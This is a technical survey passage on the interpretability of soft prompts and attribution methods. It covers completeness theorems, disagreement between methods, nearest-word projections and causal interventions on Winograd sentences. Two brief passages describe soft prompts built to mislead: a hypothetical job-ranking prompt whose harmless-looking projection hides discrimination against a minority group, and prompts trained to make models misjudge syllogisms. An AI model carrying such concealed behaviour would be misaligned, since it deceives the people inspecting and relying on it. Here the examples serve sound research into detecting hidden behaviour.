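Suppose the user wants to tell models whose output rises with the feature from models whose output falls. Specificity is the guaranteed probability of a correct verdict for every model in one group, and sensitivity is the same guarantee for the other. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

A coin toss also gets a total of 1, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee a better result than guessing.

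A soft token's mask variable $\gamma$ shows why. Consider two models, both with a margin of 4 when $\gamma=1$ and a margin of 1 when $\gamma=0$. Near $\gamma=1$, the margin is $4+2(\gamma-1)$ in the first model and $4-2(\gamma-1)$ in the second. If this is the only feature, completeness requires its score to be $4-1=3$ in both. Yet making the token slightly stronger raises the margin in the first model and lowers it in the second. The proof similarly keeps the local behaviour fixed and changes the function elsewhere to give the score any desired value.

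The theorem therefore shows that a positive score doesn't imply that increasing the feature would raise the output, and that a score of zero doesn't imply that the output is insensitive to the feature, though both inferences are common. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, attention weights or XPrompt's score, because they aren't complete, but that doesn't make them faithful.

The theorem also doesn't rule out using a complete score for its original purpose, dividing up the total difference from the baseline. In the one-feature example, the score of 3 is exactly the effect of removing the token. With several tokens, redundancy can make a token's score differ from the effect of removing it, but this is a separate problem from the one in the theorem.

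The guarantee covers every model in the class, including functions that training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues address this concern with a proof and an experiment. They prove that, for a simple family of polynomials with randomly drawn coefficients, a complete and linear score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether scores predicted which way to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

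These experiments weaken the objection but don't settle it for language models, because the networks were small and none of the datasets contained text. Jacovi and Goldberg offer a more general defence, arguing that any explanation loses information, so researchers can always find a counterexample. They argue that measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs would be more useful. A method may work well enough on Winograd sentences with T5 despite a worst-case theorem, but researchers still have to show this.

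A user can also query the model instead of relying on the scores alone. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect sensitivity to any of ten features with over 90% reliability, under certain limits on how steep the function is. Under the same limits, their formula for a single feature gives about 92% reliability with five evaluations.

Direct queries are particularly practical for soft prompts because there are so few tokens. A researcher needs only 2,184 forward passes on the 104 development examples to measure how the margin changes when each of 20 tokens is weakened by 10%, one at a time. There is little reason to infer these changes from integrated gradients, which needs many steps along a path and might still get the sign wrong.

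### Disagreement between methods

Methods that are faithful in the same sense should give similar rankings. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues compared which features different methods ranked highest, in what order and with which sign. They found that popular methods often disagree, and that practitioners often resolve the disagreement with ad hoc rules. For a prompt of 20 soft tokens, two top-five lists chosen at random would share 1.25 tokens on average, so an overlap of one or two is not evidence of agreement.

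Bastings and colleagues give an example from a BERT model that classified a film review. The token *eastwood* had the highest score by the gradient's L2 norm, the lowest by both gradient-times-input and LIME, and one in the middle by integrated gradients. Depending on the method, someone investigating whether the model associated the name with positive or negative reviews could find support for almost any conclusion.

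Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. The gradient's L2 norm measures sensitivity, while LIME estimates the effect of removing words, so both scores could be correct. Disagreement is a problem when researchers present the methods as alternative measurements of the same thing.

Results also differ between studies on which methods work best. In ERASER, gradients scored higher than attention on comprehensiveness on all seven datasets. But in Jantsch and colleagues' comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attention did well and plain gradients often did worse than random scores. The table compares their totals for other methods with those for integrated gradients, and higher is again better. LTP is their own method, and DePass and Information Flow Routes also trace information through the network.

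| Method | Factual statements | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| Information Flow Routes | −4.27 | 12.35 | −0.51 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Mean attention beat integrated gradients on all three datasets. DePass did about as well as integrated gradients on reading comprehension but did far worse than random scores on film reviews. LTP's lead would be more convincing if a separate team had found it.

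The results may differ from ERASER's because the models differ. ERASER's attention weights came from a single layer on top of a recurrent network, where each position already contained information from its neighbours, whereas Llama has attention in every layer. We can't infer from either result which method would work best for soft tokens in T5, so a method's general reputation for faithfulness is a poor reason to choose it.

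Methods for generated text also differ in how they treat indirect influence. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) criticize methods that add up only the prompt's direct influence and discard the influence of earlier generated tokens. Their method, CAGE, passes each generated token's credit back to the tokens that influenced it.

In the Winograd answer "another word", suppose *word* gets 80% of its credit from *another*, 10% from the soft prompt and 10% from the sentence. If *another* gets 30% of its own credit from the soft prompt and 70% from the sentence, passing its share back to those sources gives the soft prompt $0.1+0.8\cdot0.3=0.34$ of the credit for *word* and the sentence $0.1+0.8\cdot0.7=0.66$. Direct influence alone would make the soft prompt and the sentence look equally important for *word*.

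Walker and Ewetz report that CAGE improves faithfulness by up to 40% on average. CAGE sets negative scores to zero, so it can't show when a soft token makes an answer less likely. It also assumes that influence combines linearly. Walker and Ewetz describe it as an abstraction, not a direct account of the model's computation.

### Training models for valid masking tests

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose training models from the start to respond sensibly to missing tokens, which ordinary training does not teach them to do. They argue that researchers should do this instead of trying to repair removal tests after training.

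Under one definition, an attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the scores predict the effect of intervening on the model, to within a stated tolerance. Validity means that training prepared the model for the intervention. Zeroing a word in an ordinary language model generally fails the validity condition because the model was trained on complete text.

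Their model, Steerling-8B, learns by reconstructing text in which a special mask token replaces some of the words. The training procedure draws a masking rate between 0 and 1 and masks each token with that probability, so the model sees everything from complete to fully masked text. To score an input token, a researcher replaces it with the mask token and measures the drop in the output's logit:

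$$\alpha_i=\ell_y(x)-\ell_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $\ell_y(x)$ is the logit of output token $y$ for the full input, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with token $i$ masked. This is a removal effect with a baseline that the model was trained on.

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. That suggests the approach doesn't reduce performance much, although Steerling-8B also has other components meant to make it interpretable, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking. Jacovi and Goldberg's advice also applies here. They warn that a claim that a model is inherently interpretable needs to be verified, and that the model's explanations should face the same tests as any others.

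Training with masks would make removal effects more trustworthy, but the effects of removing two duplicate tokens one at a time still wouldn't predict the effect of removing both.

The same idea could work for soft prompts without retraining the frozen model. During prompt tuning, a researcher could randomly block attention to some of the soft tokens, so that training optimizes reduced prompts as well as the complete one. With 20 tokens and a 10% chance of blocking each, about 12% of training steps would use the whole prompt and 27% would omit exactly one token. Blocking tokens would then be a much fairer test of the finished prompt.

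However, this would probably change what the prompt learns. If training often removes tokens, the prompt may learn to store important information in several places, which would reduce the effect of removing any one token. The resulting heatmap could be more faithful than XPrompt's, but it would describe a different prompt from the one that ordinary training produces.

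## Importance and meaning: what a soft token says

Suppose a heatmap marks *truthful* as the most important word in the Mark and Pete text. The score shows readers how much the word matters, and they know from English what it contributes. With soft tokens, they have only the score. If T7 is the darkest row in XPrompt's heatmap, it may carry information about pronouns, the answer format, or which answer is more common, and its colour could be the same in each case.

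Prompts with opposite effects can have identical heatmaps. For example, in a task with two possible answers, one soft prompt could be trained on the correct labels and another on reversed labels. If the second prompt's logit margin is always the exact negative of the first's, however strong or weak each token is, the two prompts lead the model to opposite answers on every example. But each prompt has the same loss and the same slopes when measured against its own labels, so their XPrompt scores match in every cell.

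### Nearest-word projection

The usual way to interpret a soft token is to find the vocabulary word with the closest embedding. The result depends on how closeness is defined. Lester and colleagues used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) used the dot product, which also favours long embeddings. For a soft token $(1,1)$, a word with embedding $(1,\,0.9)$ is closer by cosine similarity (0.999 against 0.707), but a word with embedding $(3,0)$ is closer by dot product (3 against 1.9).

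Lester and colleagues found that the five nearest words to a soft token had closely related meanings. When they initialized a token with the name of an answer class, that name often stayed among its nearest words. With other initializations, class names still appeared, but near several tokens at once. In prompts of 100 tokens, several tokens often had the same nearest words. For BoolQ, the nearest words often included *science*, *technology* and *engineering*, and about 20% of its questions are about nature or science. These words probably reflect the subject matter, but they don't form an instruction.

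### Prompt Waywardness

Labelling the rows of a heatmap with nearest words assumes that a soft token close to a word does roughly what the word does. Khashabi and colleagues tested this by training soft prompts to solve one task while staying close to a text about something else. They minimized

$$\ell'(P)=\ell(P)+\gamma\,\frac{\|P-E(T)\|^2}{L}$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary task loss, $E(T)$ contains the embeddings of the chosen text $T$, and $L$ is the number of tokens. The constant $\gamma$ sets how strongly the text attracts the prompt, and at $\gamma=0$ the method is ordinary prompt tuning. Khashabi and colleagues mostly used 0.01 and started each prompt at the embeddings of the text itself.

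The experiment used GPT-2 Large (774 million weights), five classification tasks and 62 texts. Thirty-two of the texts were instructions for unrelated tasks, and the other 30 were random samples, including a line of C++ code, from a large collection. The table gives averages over all texts and three random seeds. Overlap is the $F_1$ score between the prompt's nearest words and the chosen text.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, prompt near the text | Overlap with the text |
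|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer wanted | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

Accuracy fell by an average of about 1.4% of its original value. Texts that correctly described the task did no better, and their average drop was 1.6%. On two-class film review classification, the drop shrank from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. Very short prompts were harder to steer, and with four tokens the overlap stayed below 60%.

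This is possible because many vectors share the same nearest word. If a word's embedding is at distance $r$ from the closest other word's embedding, every vector within $r/2$ of it has that word as its nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance. A soft token can therefore change slightly in any of its coordinates and keep the same label, while the layers above can turn these small changes into large differences in output.

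In some of the published examples, the informative words were the ones that didn't match the text. One prompt for sorting film reviews into five classes projected exactly to a sentence about "passive sheep" and scored 51.2%. Another projected to the same sentence with *terrible*, one of the five class names, in place of *passive*, and scored 53.6%. Nearest words can therefore contain clues, but someone who didn't already know the task could hardly recognize *terrible* as one.

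Khashabi and colleagues forced the prompts towards misleading texts, so their experiment shows that such prompts exist, not that ordinary training often produces them. But in ordinary training, the vectors often start as word embeddings and may not move far. In Zhang and colleagues' distillation study, 84–100% of the vectors kept their initial word as nearest neighbour. XPrompt's soft tokens also started from sampled words, so a nearest-word label on row T7 might only be the word that token started from.

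A fairer test is to replace the soft tokens with their nearest words and measure how much of the gain remains. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports this test for soft prompts of one to three tokens that help a vision-language model find objects in images. Over nine datasets, average precision was 8.9 without a soft prompt, 13.1 with it, and 9.9 with the nearest words. The main text describes this as retaining most of the adaptation, but the words kept about 24% of the gain by these averages. The appendix gives 33%, counting only the six datasets where the words beat the original model.

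### Training prompts to be readable

Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, propose two criteria for an interpretable prompt. A prompt is *faithful* if its nearest words accurately represent it, and *scrutable* if people can understand those words. They suggest measuring faithfulness by the distance between the soft tokens and the words, by the difference in the model's logits, or by the difference in task performance. They use low perplexity under GPT2-XL as the measure of scrutability.

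Khashabi and colleagues' prompts show why the choice between these measures matters. The prompts lie close to their words, and many of the words form normal sentences, so they would score well on distance and perplexity. But an instruction for an unrelated task would presumably make a poor prompt for classifying news, so they would do poorly on performance.

Patel and colleagues then tried to train readable prompts directly. They used RLPrompt, which searches for prompts made of real words, added a penalty for high perplexity, and had DistilGPT2 classify film reviews. Without the penalty, the five-word prompt "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" reached 81% accuracy. With a small penalty, the prompt became "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely" and accuracy fell to 71%. When only perplexity counted, accuracy was 50%. The words became more common but no more related to film reviews.

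They conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and performance. But the more predictable prompts weren't any more informative, so the results support only the narrower claim that lowering perplexity reduced accuracy in this search. Khashabi and colleagues had already produced readable projections with an average performance loss of under 2%, so the difficult part is making the text both readable and true to the prompt.

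Their other experiment used PEZ, which computes each gradient at the nearest words but applies it to the continuous vectors. On BoolQ with the smallest T5, PEZ scored 38%, the same as no prompt, while an ordinary soft prompt scored 62%. The two scores add up to 100%, as they would if one model always answered "no" and the other always answered "yes". This comparison may therefore be weak evidence about soft prompts that have learned a task.

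### Descriptions generated by the model

Instead of matching each soft token to a word, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, use the frozen model to generate a description of the whole prompt. Their method, InSPEcT, has three steps:

1. Run the soft prompt through the model and save the vectors at its positions in one layer.
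2. Write a second prompt with several task descriptions and their class names, followed by a row of placeholder letters.
3. Run the second prompt, replace the placeholders' vectors in a chosen layer with the saved ones, and let the model continue the text.

Ramati and colleagues trained 12 soft prompts per task, with 7 to 56 tokens, and saved them at several stages of training. The best descriptions of the tasks named every class. For two-class film reviews, one description was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". On average, more accurate prompts gave better descriptions, as did longer ones. The class names also appeared when the second prompt was empty or nonsensical, so the examples in that prompt can't have been the only source of the names.

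InSPEcT can also reveal shortcuts. In SNLI, some words are misleadingly associated with particular answers, such as *outside* with the answer that one sentence follows from another. Ramati and colleagues trained ten prompts on SNLI and prompted the model to list the features it used for each answer. When the output contained one of these words, the model also tended to give the associated answer too often. The sign test for this link has a $p$-value of about $3\times10^{-11}$, but it pools repeated checkpoints from the same ten training runs, so the observations aren't independent. The link could also arise because both the words and the biased answers become more common as training proceeds.

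Ramati and colleagues note that the descriptions are sometimes unclear, especially early in training, and that their experiments cover only classification. They left one of their five tasks out of the results because accuracy and interpretability were low. They also haven't tested whether editing a description and converting it back into a soft prompt would change the model's behaviour accordingly.

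A bigger practical problem is choosing the layers. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) report that most combinations of layers produce nonsense. A model with 32 layers has 1,024 combinations, and they searched for the one whose descriptions best matched the known tasks. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar soft prompt has no known description to match. On their own classification tasks, the combination chosen on training tasks recovered none of the class names for new tasks.

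Kongsomjit and colleagues instead trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to translate soft prompts into text. One copy, trained on soft prompts for thousands of synthetic classification tasks, recovered 80% of the class names on new tasks of the same kind. For a task about five instruments, it listed all five but wrongly added harp, cello and banjo. When used as ordinary prompts, the translators' descriptions kept on average 32% of the soft prompts' performance.

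The translator learned to output each task's description, which Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge only approximates what the soft prompt learned. If a soft prompt solves its task through a shortcut, this training still rewards the translator for naming the intended task. The translator may therefore be less suitable than InSPEcT for finding unwanted behaviour.

### Soft prompts trained inside a sentence

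Researchers can also ask a model directly what a soft prompt means. The blog post *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) trained four soft tokens to imitate the effect of "Be concise" on the small model Gemma 3 4B. Measured by KL divergence, the tokens closed 97% of the gap to the model with the real instruction. When asked to describe them, the model gave muddled answers such as "Rewrite." When asked about a soft prompt that made it respond in Spanish, the model answered in Spanish but could not state the instruction.

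The post's solution is to train the soft tokens inside short sentences such as "Be ___." or "You should ___." The tokens then have to work where the model expects an ordinary word or phrase. The new prompt for conciseness closed 99% of the gap, and its descriptions included "Be concise." The model now described the Spanish prompt in English as "Please respond in Spanish."

The post also compares internal features using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's vectors into parts that often correspond to recognizable concepts. The real instruction to be concise activated 532 features. The ordinary soft prompt activated 5 of them, and the one trained inside sentences activated 36, including features for brevity. This is a clear improvement but only 7% of the total, so this soft prompt and the instruction are still very different inside the model.

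Descriptions were less consistent for a theatrical literary style, which had no obvious text instruction and was produced by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations. The new soft prompt closed 66% of the gap, compared with 76% for the ordinary one. Its descriptions included "Emulate J.G. Ballard." and a request to speak for an invented character. *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026), a companion summary, adds William S. Burroughs to these examples and concludes that no single description captures the whole behaviour. The post calls its evidence preliminary. The method also requires a new training run, so it can't explain a soft prompt already trained in the usual way.

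A model's description of a soft prompt can also depend on what else is in the question. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports a small arithmetic experiment with four soft prompts of ten tokens each, trained for addition or multiplication with one- or two-digit numbers. All 40 tokens had the same nearest vocabulary item, a rare musical symbol. When asked about the tokens alone, the model produced incoherent text. When the question also contained numbers, as in training, it often named the operation correctly. The exception was the prompt for adding one-digit numbers, which the model most often described as completing a sequence, even though the prompt produced the right sum 96% of the time.

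### Reading a soft prompt by its behaviour

Researchers can also work out what a soft prompt does by changing the task and checking which answers change. In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, Chen (2026) trained soft prompts to make models misjudge syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Chen trained one set to turn correct "valid" answers into "invalid". In a Qwen model with 35 billion weights, the prompts for this and a related task reversed 72–90% of the targeted answers on logical forms that weren't in the training data.

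Chen considered three explanations. The prompts might favour a fixed answer letter, favour the answer "invalid" whatever its letter, or change how the model reasons about logic. Assigning the letters at random didn't remove the effect, which rules out the first explanation. Adding 2 points directly to the score of "invalid" reversed 78.3% of the valid cases, so a general preference for that answer is enough to produce reversals on this scale. Prompts trained on one task reversed at most 12.1% of answers on the other, which asks whether statements can all be true together. This result is hard to reconcile with a general change in reasoning.

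Chen concludes that the prompts' main effect is a broad preference for one answer. This description is useful, and a list of nearest words could not have established it. But it is incomplete, because simple shifts in the scores poorly predicted how far individual targeted examples moved in the Qwen models. The main test set also contained only six valid forms, each in four wordings.

Behavioural tests can also show how much a soft prompt contributes to a task and how much written instructions do. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, trained 32 soft tokens to make models rate chatbot replies as people did, on scales from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. They trained some prompts with a written rubric and others without one. For Qwen 3.5 9B, agreement with people was slightly higher without the rubric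 on all three scales. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was lower without the rubric on all three. On toxicity, it was 0.752 with the rubric and 0.583 without it, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The soft tokens for Qwen can therefore carry enough information to replace the rubric. But Janusko and colleagues trained a new set of tokens for this test, so the tokens trained alongside a rubric may not contain the same information. In the version without a rubric, they also forced the model to choose one of the five digits, which could explain Qwen's small gains.

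Even when a soft prompt performs well without a rubric, it is unclear what its tokens encode. With the standard rubric and no soft prompt, Llama partly reversed the toxicity scale, and flipping its ratings raised agreement from −0.539 to 0.391. A soft prompt could therefore raise agreement a lot just by conveying that 5 means polite. Janusko and colleagues suggest that their prompts combine knowledge of the task, calibration of the scale and habits of the human raters, and say their experiments can't separate these.

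### Two prompts with the same scores

Two soft prompts for the Winograd task could each get 90 of the 104 development examples right and have identical importance scores in every row. The nearest words of prompt A are about pronouns and common sense, while those of prompt B form a line of computer code. None of this information shows whether the prompts do the same thing, but most readers would probably trust A more.

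The model makes 14 errors with each prompt. If the errors fall on the same sentences, the prompts agree on every answer. If the errors don't overlap, the prompts disagree on 28 sentences, more than a quarter of the set. Comparing the answers one by one is therefore more informative than comparing accuracy, scores or nearest words. A researcher could then swap the names in the sentences, rephrase the template and compare the logit margins. If A and B still behave alike, the difference in their nearest words has no practical importance. If they don't, the sentences where they differ show what distinguishes them.

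The arithmetic prompts are the reverse case. They have the same nearest vocabulary items, but some make the model add and others make it multiply.

Behavioural tests are also limited, because two prompts that agree on every tested sentence may differ on others. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company selling a soft prompt for ranking job applicants. The prompt's nearest words describe a harmless task, and the customer's test data does not include the minority group that the prompt discriminates against, so neither the projection nor the test would reveal the discrimination.

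### Whether one soft token has a meaning

The most successful attempts to recover meaning describe the whole soft prompt, and there are good reasons to doubt that its tokens have separate meanings. Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to two soft tokens with value vectors $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$. Other positions receive the average of these vectors, $(2,2)$, multiplied by the prompt's share of the attention. Two tokens with the value vector $(2,2)$ would have the same effect, even though neither of the original tokens has that vector.

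Chen's experiments suggest that how much the order of soft tokens matters depends on the model. Shuffling the tokens preserved much of their effect in Qwen3-8B, weakened it in the larger Qwen model and removed most of it in Gemma 4 31B. Even in Qwen3-8B, where order matters less, a token might not have the same effect without the others.

Ordinary text has the same problem on a smaller scale. If a model splits *skeptical* into *skept* and *ical*, few people would ask what *ical* means in the sentence. The four soft tokens trained inside "Be ___." are probably best treated the same way, as pieces of one phrase. A one-token prompt avoids the problem because the token is the entire prompt.

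A researcher can still ask what a soft token does within a particular prompt, for example by removing T7 and checking which Winograd answers change. If most of the changes involve sentences where the correct output is "another word", T7 probably helps the model produce that answer when the other 19 tokens are present. This claim is narrower than saying what T7 means, but it can be tested on new sentences.

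## What attribution can show about Winograd answers

XPrompt's heatmap supports at most the claim that a soft token, such as T7, matters for the Winograd dataset as a whole. It can't show that the model answered "another word" in one example because the text contained *truthful*, since each score is an average over the training examples and no score belongs to a word. T7 could be the darkest row in the map and still have no effect on the answer about Mark and Pete.

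To support a claim about one answer, the scores must be computed for that example and cover the words of the text as well as the soft tokens. They must also use a target that compares the two possible answers, since a word can make both more likely.

### Scores for one answer over another

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, explain why a model predicted one token instead of another. They call the token it didn't predict the foil. Where an ordinary gradient score starts from the logit $q(a)$ of the predicted token, theirs starts from its difference from the foil's logit $q(b)$:

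$$g^*_i=\nabla_{x_i}\big(q(a)-q(b)\big),\qquad S^*_i=g^*_i\cdot x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of input token $i$. This is gradient-times-input with a new target, and it equals the ordinary score for $a$ minus the ordinary score for $b$. Yin and Neubig also define contrastive versions of the gradient norm and of the effect of zeroing a token. The contrastive norm is the norm of the difference between the two answers' gradients, which can differ from the difference between their norms. If a token's gradients for $a$ and $b$ are $(3,0)$ and $(3,1)$, their L1 norms are 3 and 4, so subtracting the norms gives $-1$, but the L1 norm of the difference is 1.

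In one example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with *barking*. Ordinary gradient-times-input usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here *from*, which requires a verb ending in "-ing". When the scores compare *barking* with an alternative word, called a foil, the most important word depends on the foil. It is *dog* when the foil is *crying*, and *stop* when the foil is *walking*.

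A contrastive target also settles one of the choices that reordered tokens in Nguyen's experiment, the choice between logit and log-probability. A log-probability is a logit minus a normalizing term that is the same for every vocabulary item, so the term cancels:

$$\log P(a)-\log P(b)=q(a)-q(b)$$

Yin and Neubig tested their scores on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. In "Katherine can't help herself", the deciding word is *Katherine*, which rules out *himself*. They used 12 sets of pairs, wrote rules to find the deciding word, and checked how highly each method ranked it for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. The contrastive scores generally ranked it higher than the ordinary scores, which did not always beat random ones. The advantage was usually larger when the deciding word was further from the prediction. They also report that contrastive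 maps made people significantly better at predicting which of two words the model would choose.

The grammatical examples are easier than Winograd sentences in one respect, because a single word usually determines the answer. In the Winograd example, *truthful* indicates Mark only when combined with the earlier clause about who lied to whom.

### A worked schema pair

The Mark and Pete sentences show what contrastive scores should look like if a model uses the decisive word. In Ma and colleagues' template, the candidate is *Pete*, so the margin to explain is the logit of *Pete* minus the logit of *another*. This margin should be positive when the text ends in *skeptical* and negative when it ends in *truthful*.

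The numbers below are invented. As with integrated gradients, the scores and the baseline margin add up to the actual margin. The baseline replaces every word and soft token with the same neutral vector, so its margin is the same for both sentences.

| Part of the input | Score with *skeptical* | Score with *truthful* |
|---|---|---|
| *skeptical* or *truthful* | 2.0 | −1.6 |
| *lies* | 0.4 | −0.4 |
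| Other words and template | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Soft token T7 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Soft token T12 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Other 18 soft tokens | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Margin at the baseline | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| **Margin** | **2.0** | **−4.0** |

The model gets both sentences right, and the special word has the largest score in each. Its score changes sign when the word changes, as it should. The score of *lies* changes sign too, although that word is the same in both sentences, because what the lies imply about *he* depends on how the text ends.

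T7 and T12 are also identical in both sentences, but only T7 pushes towards the right answer each time, which is *Pete* with *skeptical* and *another* with *truthful*. T12 pushes towards *another* in both, which helps with *truthful* and hurts with *skeptical*. The average absolute score is 0.8 for both tokens, so an unsigned heatmap would give them the same colour.

A map of only one sentence can mislead. Suppose a second model answers "another word" to both versions, and *skeptical* and *truthful* both score −1.6. Its map for the *truthful* sentence would look excellent, because the answer is correct and the decisive word has a strong score. The map for the other sentence would show that the word's meaning made no difference.

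The margin also compares only two tokens. If the model is more likely to write *Mark* than either of them, the scores still add up correctly, but they explain a choice between two answers that the model wouldn't give. A researcher should therefore check what the model writes before drawing the map.

### How often contrastive maps explain real errors

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 926 errors that small Qwen3 models made on four benchmarks, covering instruction following, agent tasks, mathematics and coding. For each error, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led the model toward a correct response. They then used AttnLRP to divide the difference between the two tokens' logits among the input tokens.

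Most errors did not get an attribution map, because only 17% to 41% of them, depending on the benchmark, had a clear wrong token and a suitable alternative. On instruction following and agent tasks, about two thirds of all errors were excluded because no alternative led to a correct continuation. Winograd examples largely avoid this problem, since the two competing answers are known in advance.

The map usually revealed a cause for the remaining errors, except in mathematics, where many stayed unexplained. An appendix gives exact numbers for 57 errors on three of the benchmarks, and the input map revealed no cause for 23 of them. The percentages in the main text imply about 145 suitable errors on those benchmarks, so it is unclear how Tan and colleagues arrived at 57. If a fifth of errors are suitable and 60% of those have an informative map, the maps help with about one error in eight.

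Deciding whether a map was informative also took judgement. Two people sorted the errors into three groups: explained by the input map, explained only by a more detailed graph of the model's layers, or not explained. At first they agreed on 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After discussing the definitions, they agreed on 88% of 34 coding errors.

The most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant word. In one example, the prompt asked for a travel plan without commas, and the smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. The word *commas* in the instruction should have counted against the comma, as it did in a larger model, but it didn't. This plausibly explains the error, but the pattern also partly follows from the arithmetic. The scores roughly add up to the difference between the two tokens' logits, so whenever the wrong token has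 the higher logit, the evidence for the right one must have received too little weight or something else too much. The scores help locate the problem but don't explain why the weights were wrong.

In a separate test on 60 errors, masking an average of 1.7 of the highest-scoring tokens made the model drop its wrong token, compared with 3.7 when the scores came from plain gradients. The comparison doesn't include masking randomly chosen tokens, and a model that drops one wrong token may replace it with another.

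For a Winograd error, the equivalent finding would be a near-zero score for *skeptical* when the model wrongly answers "another word". This would show that the model made little use of the word, but not whether it lacks the relevant knowledge about lying or failed to apply it.

### Choosing the referent by attention

Klein and Nabi (2019), in *Attention Is (not) All You Need for Commonsense Reasoning*, answered Winograd questions from attention weights alone. They used BERT-base, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, without further training. In each head, they compared the attention between the pronoun and each candidate referent, kept the largest value, and set the rest to zero. A candidate's score is the sum of its remaining values, divided by the total for all candidates.

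For example, suppose there are only three heads:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Sum of values kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | **0.30** | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Pete | 0.10 | **0.20** | **0.04** | 0.24 | 0.44 |

The method chooses Mark, although Pete gets more attention in two of the three heads.

On 273 Winograd sentences, the method was right 60.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 57.1% for the best earlier system in Klein and Nabi's comparison. The standard error is about 3 points, so the method was clearly better than guessing but not clearly better than that system. It also answered 68.3% of a set of 60 related pronoun problems correctly.

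If the 273 sentences are treated as complete pairs, the 60.3% result implies that attention responds to the special word at least some of the time. A method that picked the same name in both sentences of every pair would score exactly 50%. For a method to score 60.3%, the share of pairs with two correct choices must exceed the share with two wrong ones by about 21 percentage points.

However, the method never uses BERT's own prediction. It shows that attention contains some information about the right referent, but not that BERT relies on this information when it fills in a word. Testing whether it does requires changing something inside the model and observing the output.

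### Swapping information between the two sentences

Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, made such changes on 200 schema pairs. They mainly studied the largest version of ALBERT, a model that predicts hidden words. One pair consists of "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful" and the same sentence with "available" as the last word. They hid the pronoun and compared the probabilities of *Paul* and *George* in its place.

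Their method, an interchange intervention, uses both sentences of a pair. They run the model on the *available* sentence and save the vector at one position in one layer. Then they run it on the *successful* sentence, replacing the vector at the same position and layer with the saved one. If the model's preference moves from *Paul* to *George*, the saved vector carried information that distinguishes the two sentences.

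To measure the effect, Yamakoshi and colleagues divide the probability of the right noun by that of the wrong noun, before and after the swap:

$$\log E=\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\bigg|_{\text{before}}-\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\bigg|_{\text{after}}$$

If the model favours *Paul* by 4 to 1 before the swap and *George* by 2 to 1 afterwards, the ratio falls from 4 to 0.5, and $\log E=\log 8\approx 2.1$.

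They analysed 58 pairs on which the model was right about both sentences, including in a grammatical control version. Swapping the vector of the special word greatly changed the prediction in the early layers, but this effect began to fade around layer 9 of 12. Swaps began to have an effect at layer 6 for the hidden pronoun, layer 7 for other words in the sentence, and layer 9 for the two nouns. The information therefore seems to spread from the special word through the rest of the sentence before it reaches the nouns.

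Yamakoshi and colleagues then swapped the outputs of single attention heads. Of ALBERT's 64 heads, 23 had a significant effect in at least one layer and position, and 11 passed the strictest threshold, $p<0.001$. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so each head number refers to the same head throughout. They also swapped queries, keys and values separately to trace roughly how information moves through the sentence. Heads 8 and 11 pass information from the special word to other parts of the sentence, and heads 45 and 53 bring it to the two nouns. In the last layer, head 60 makes the hidden pronoun attend to one noun more than the other.

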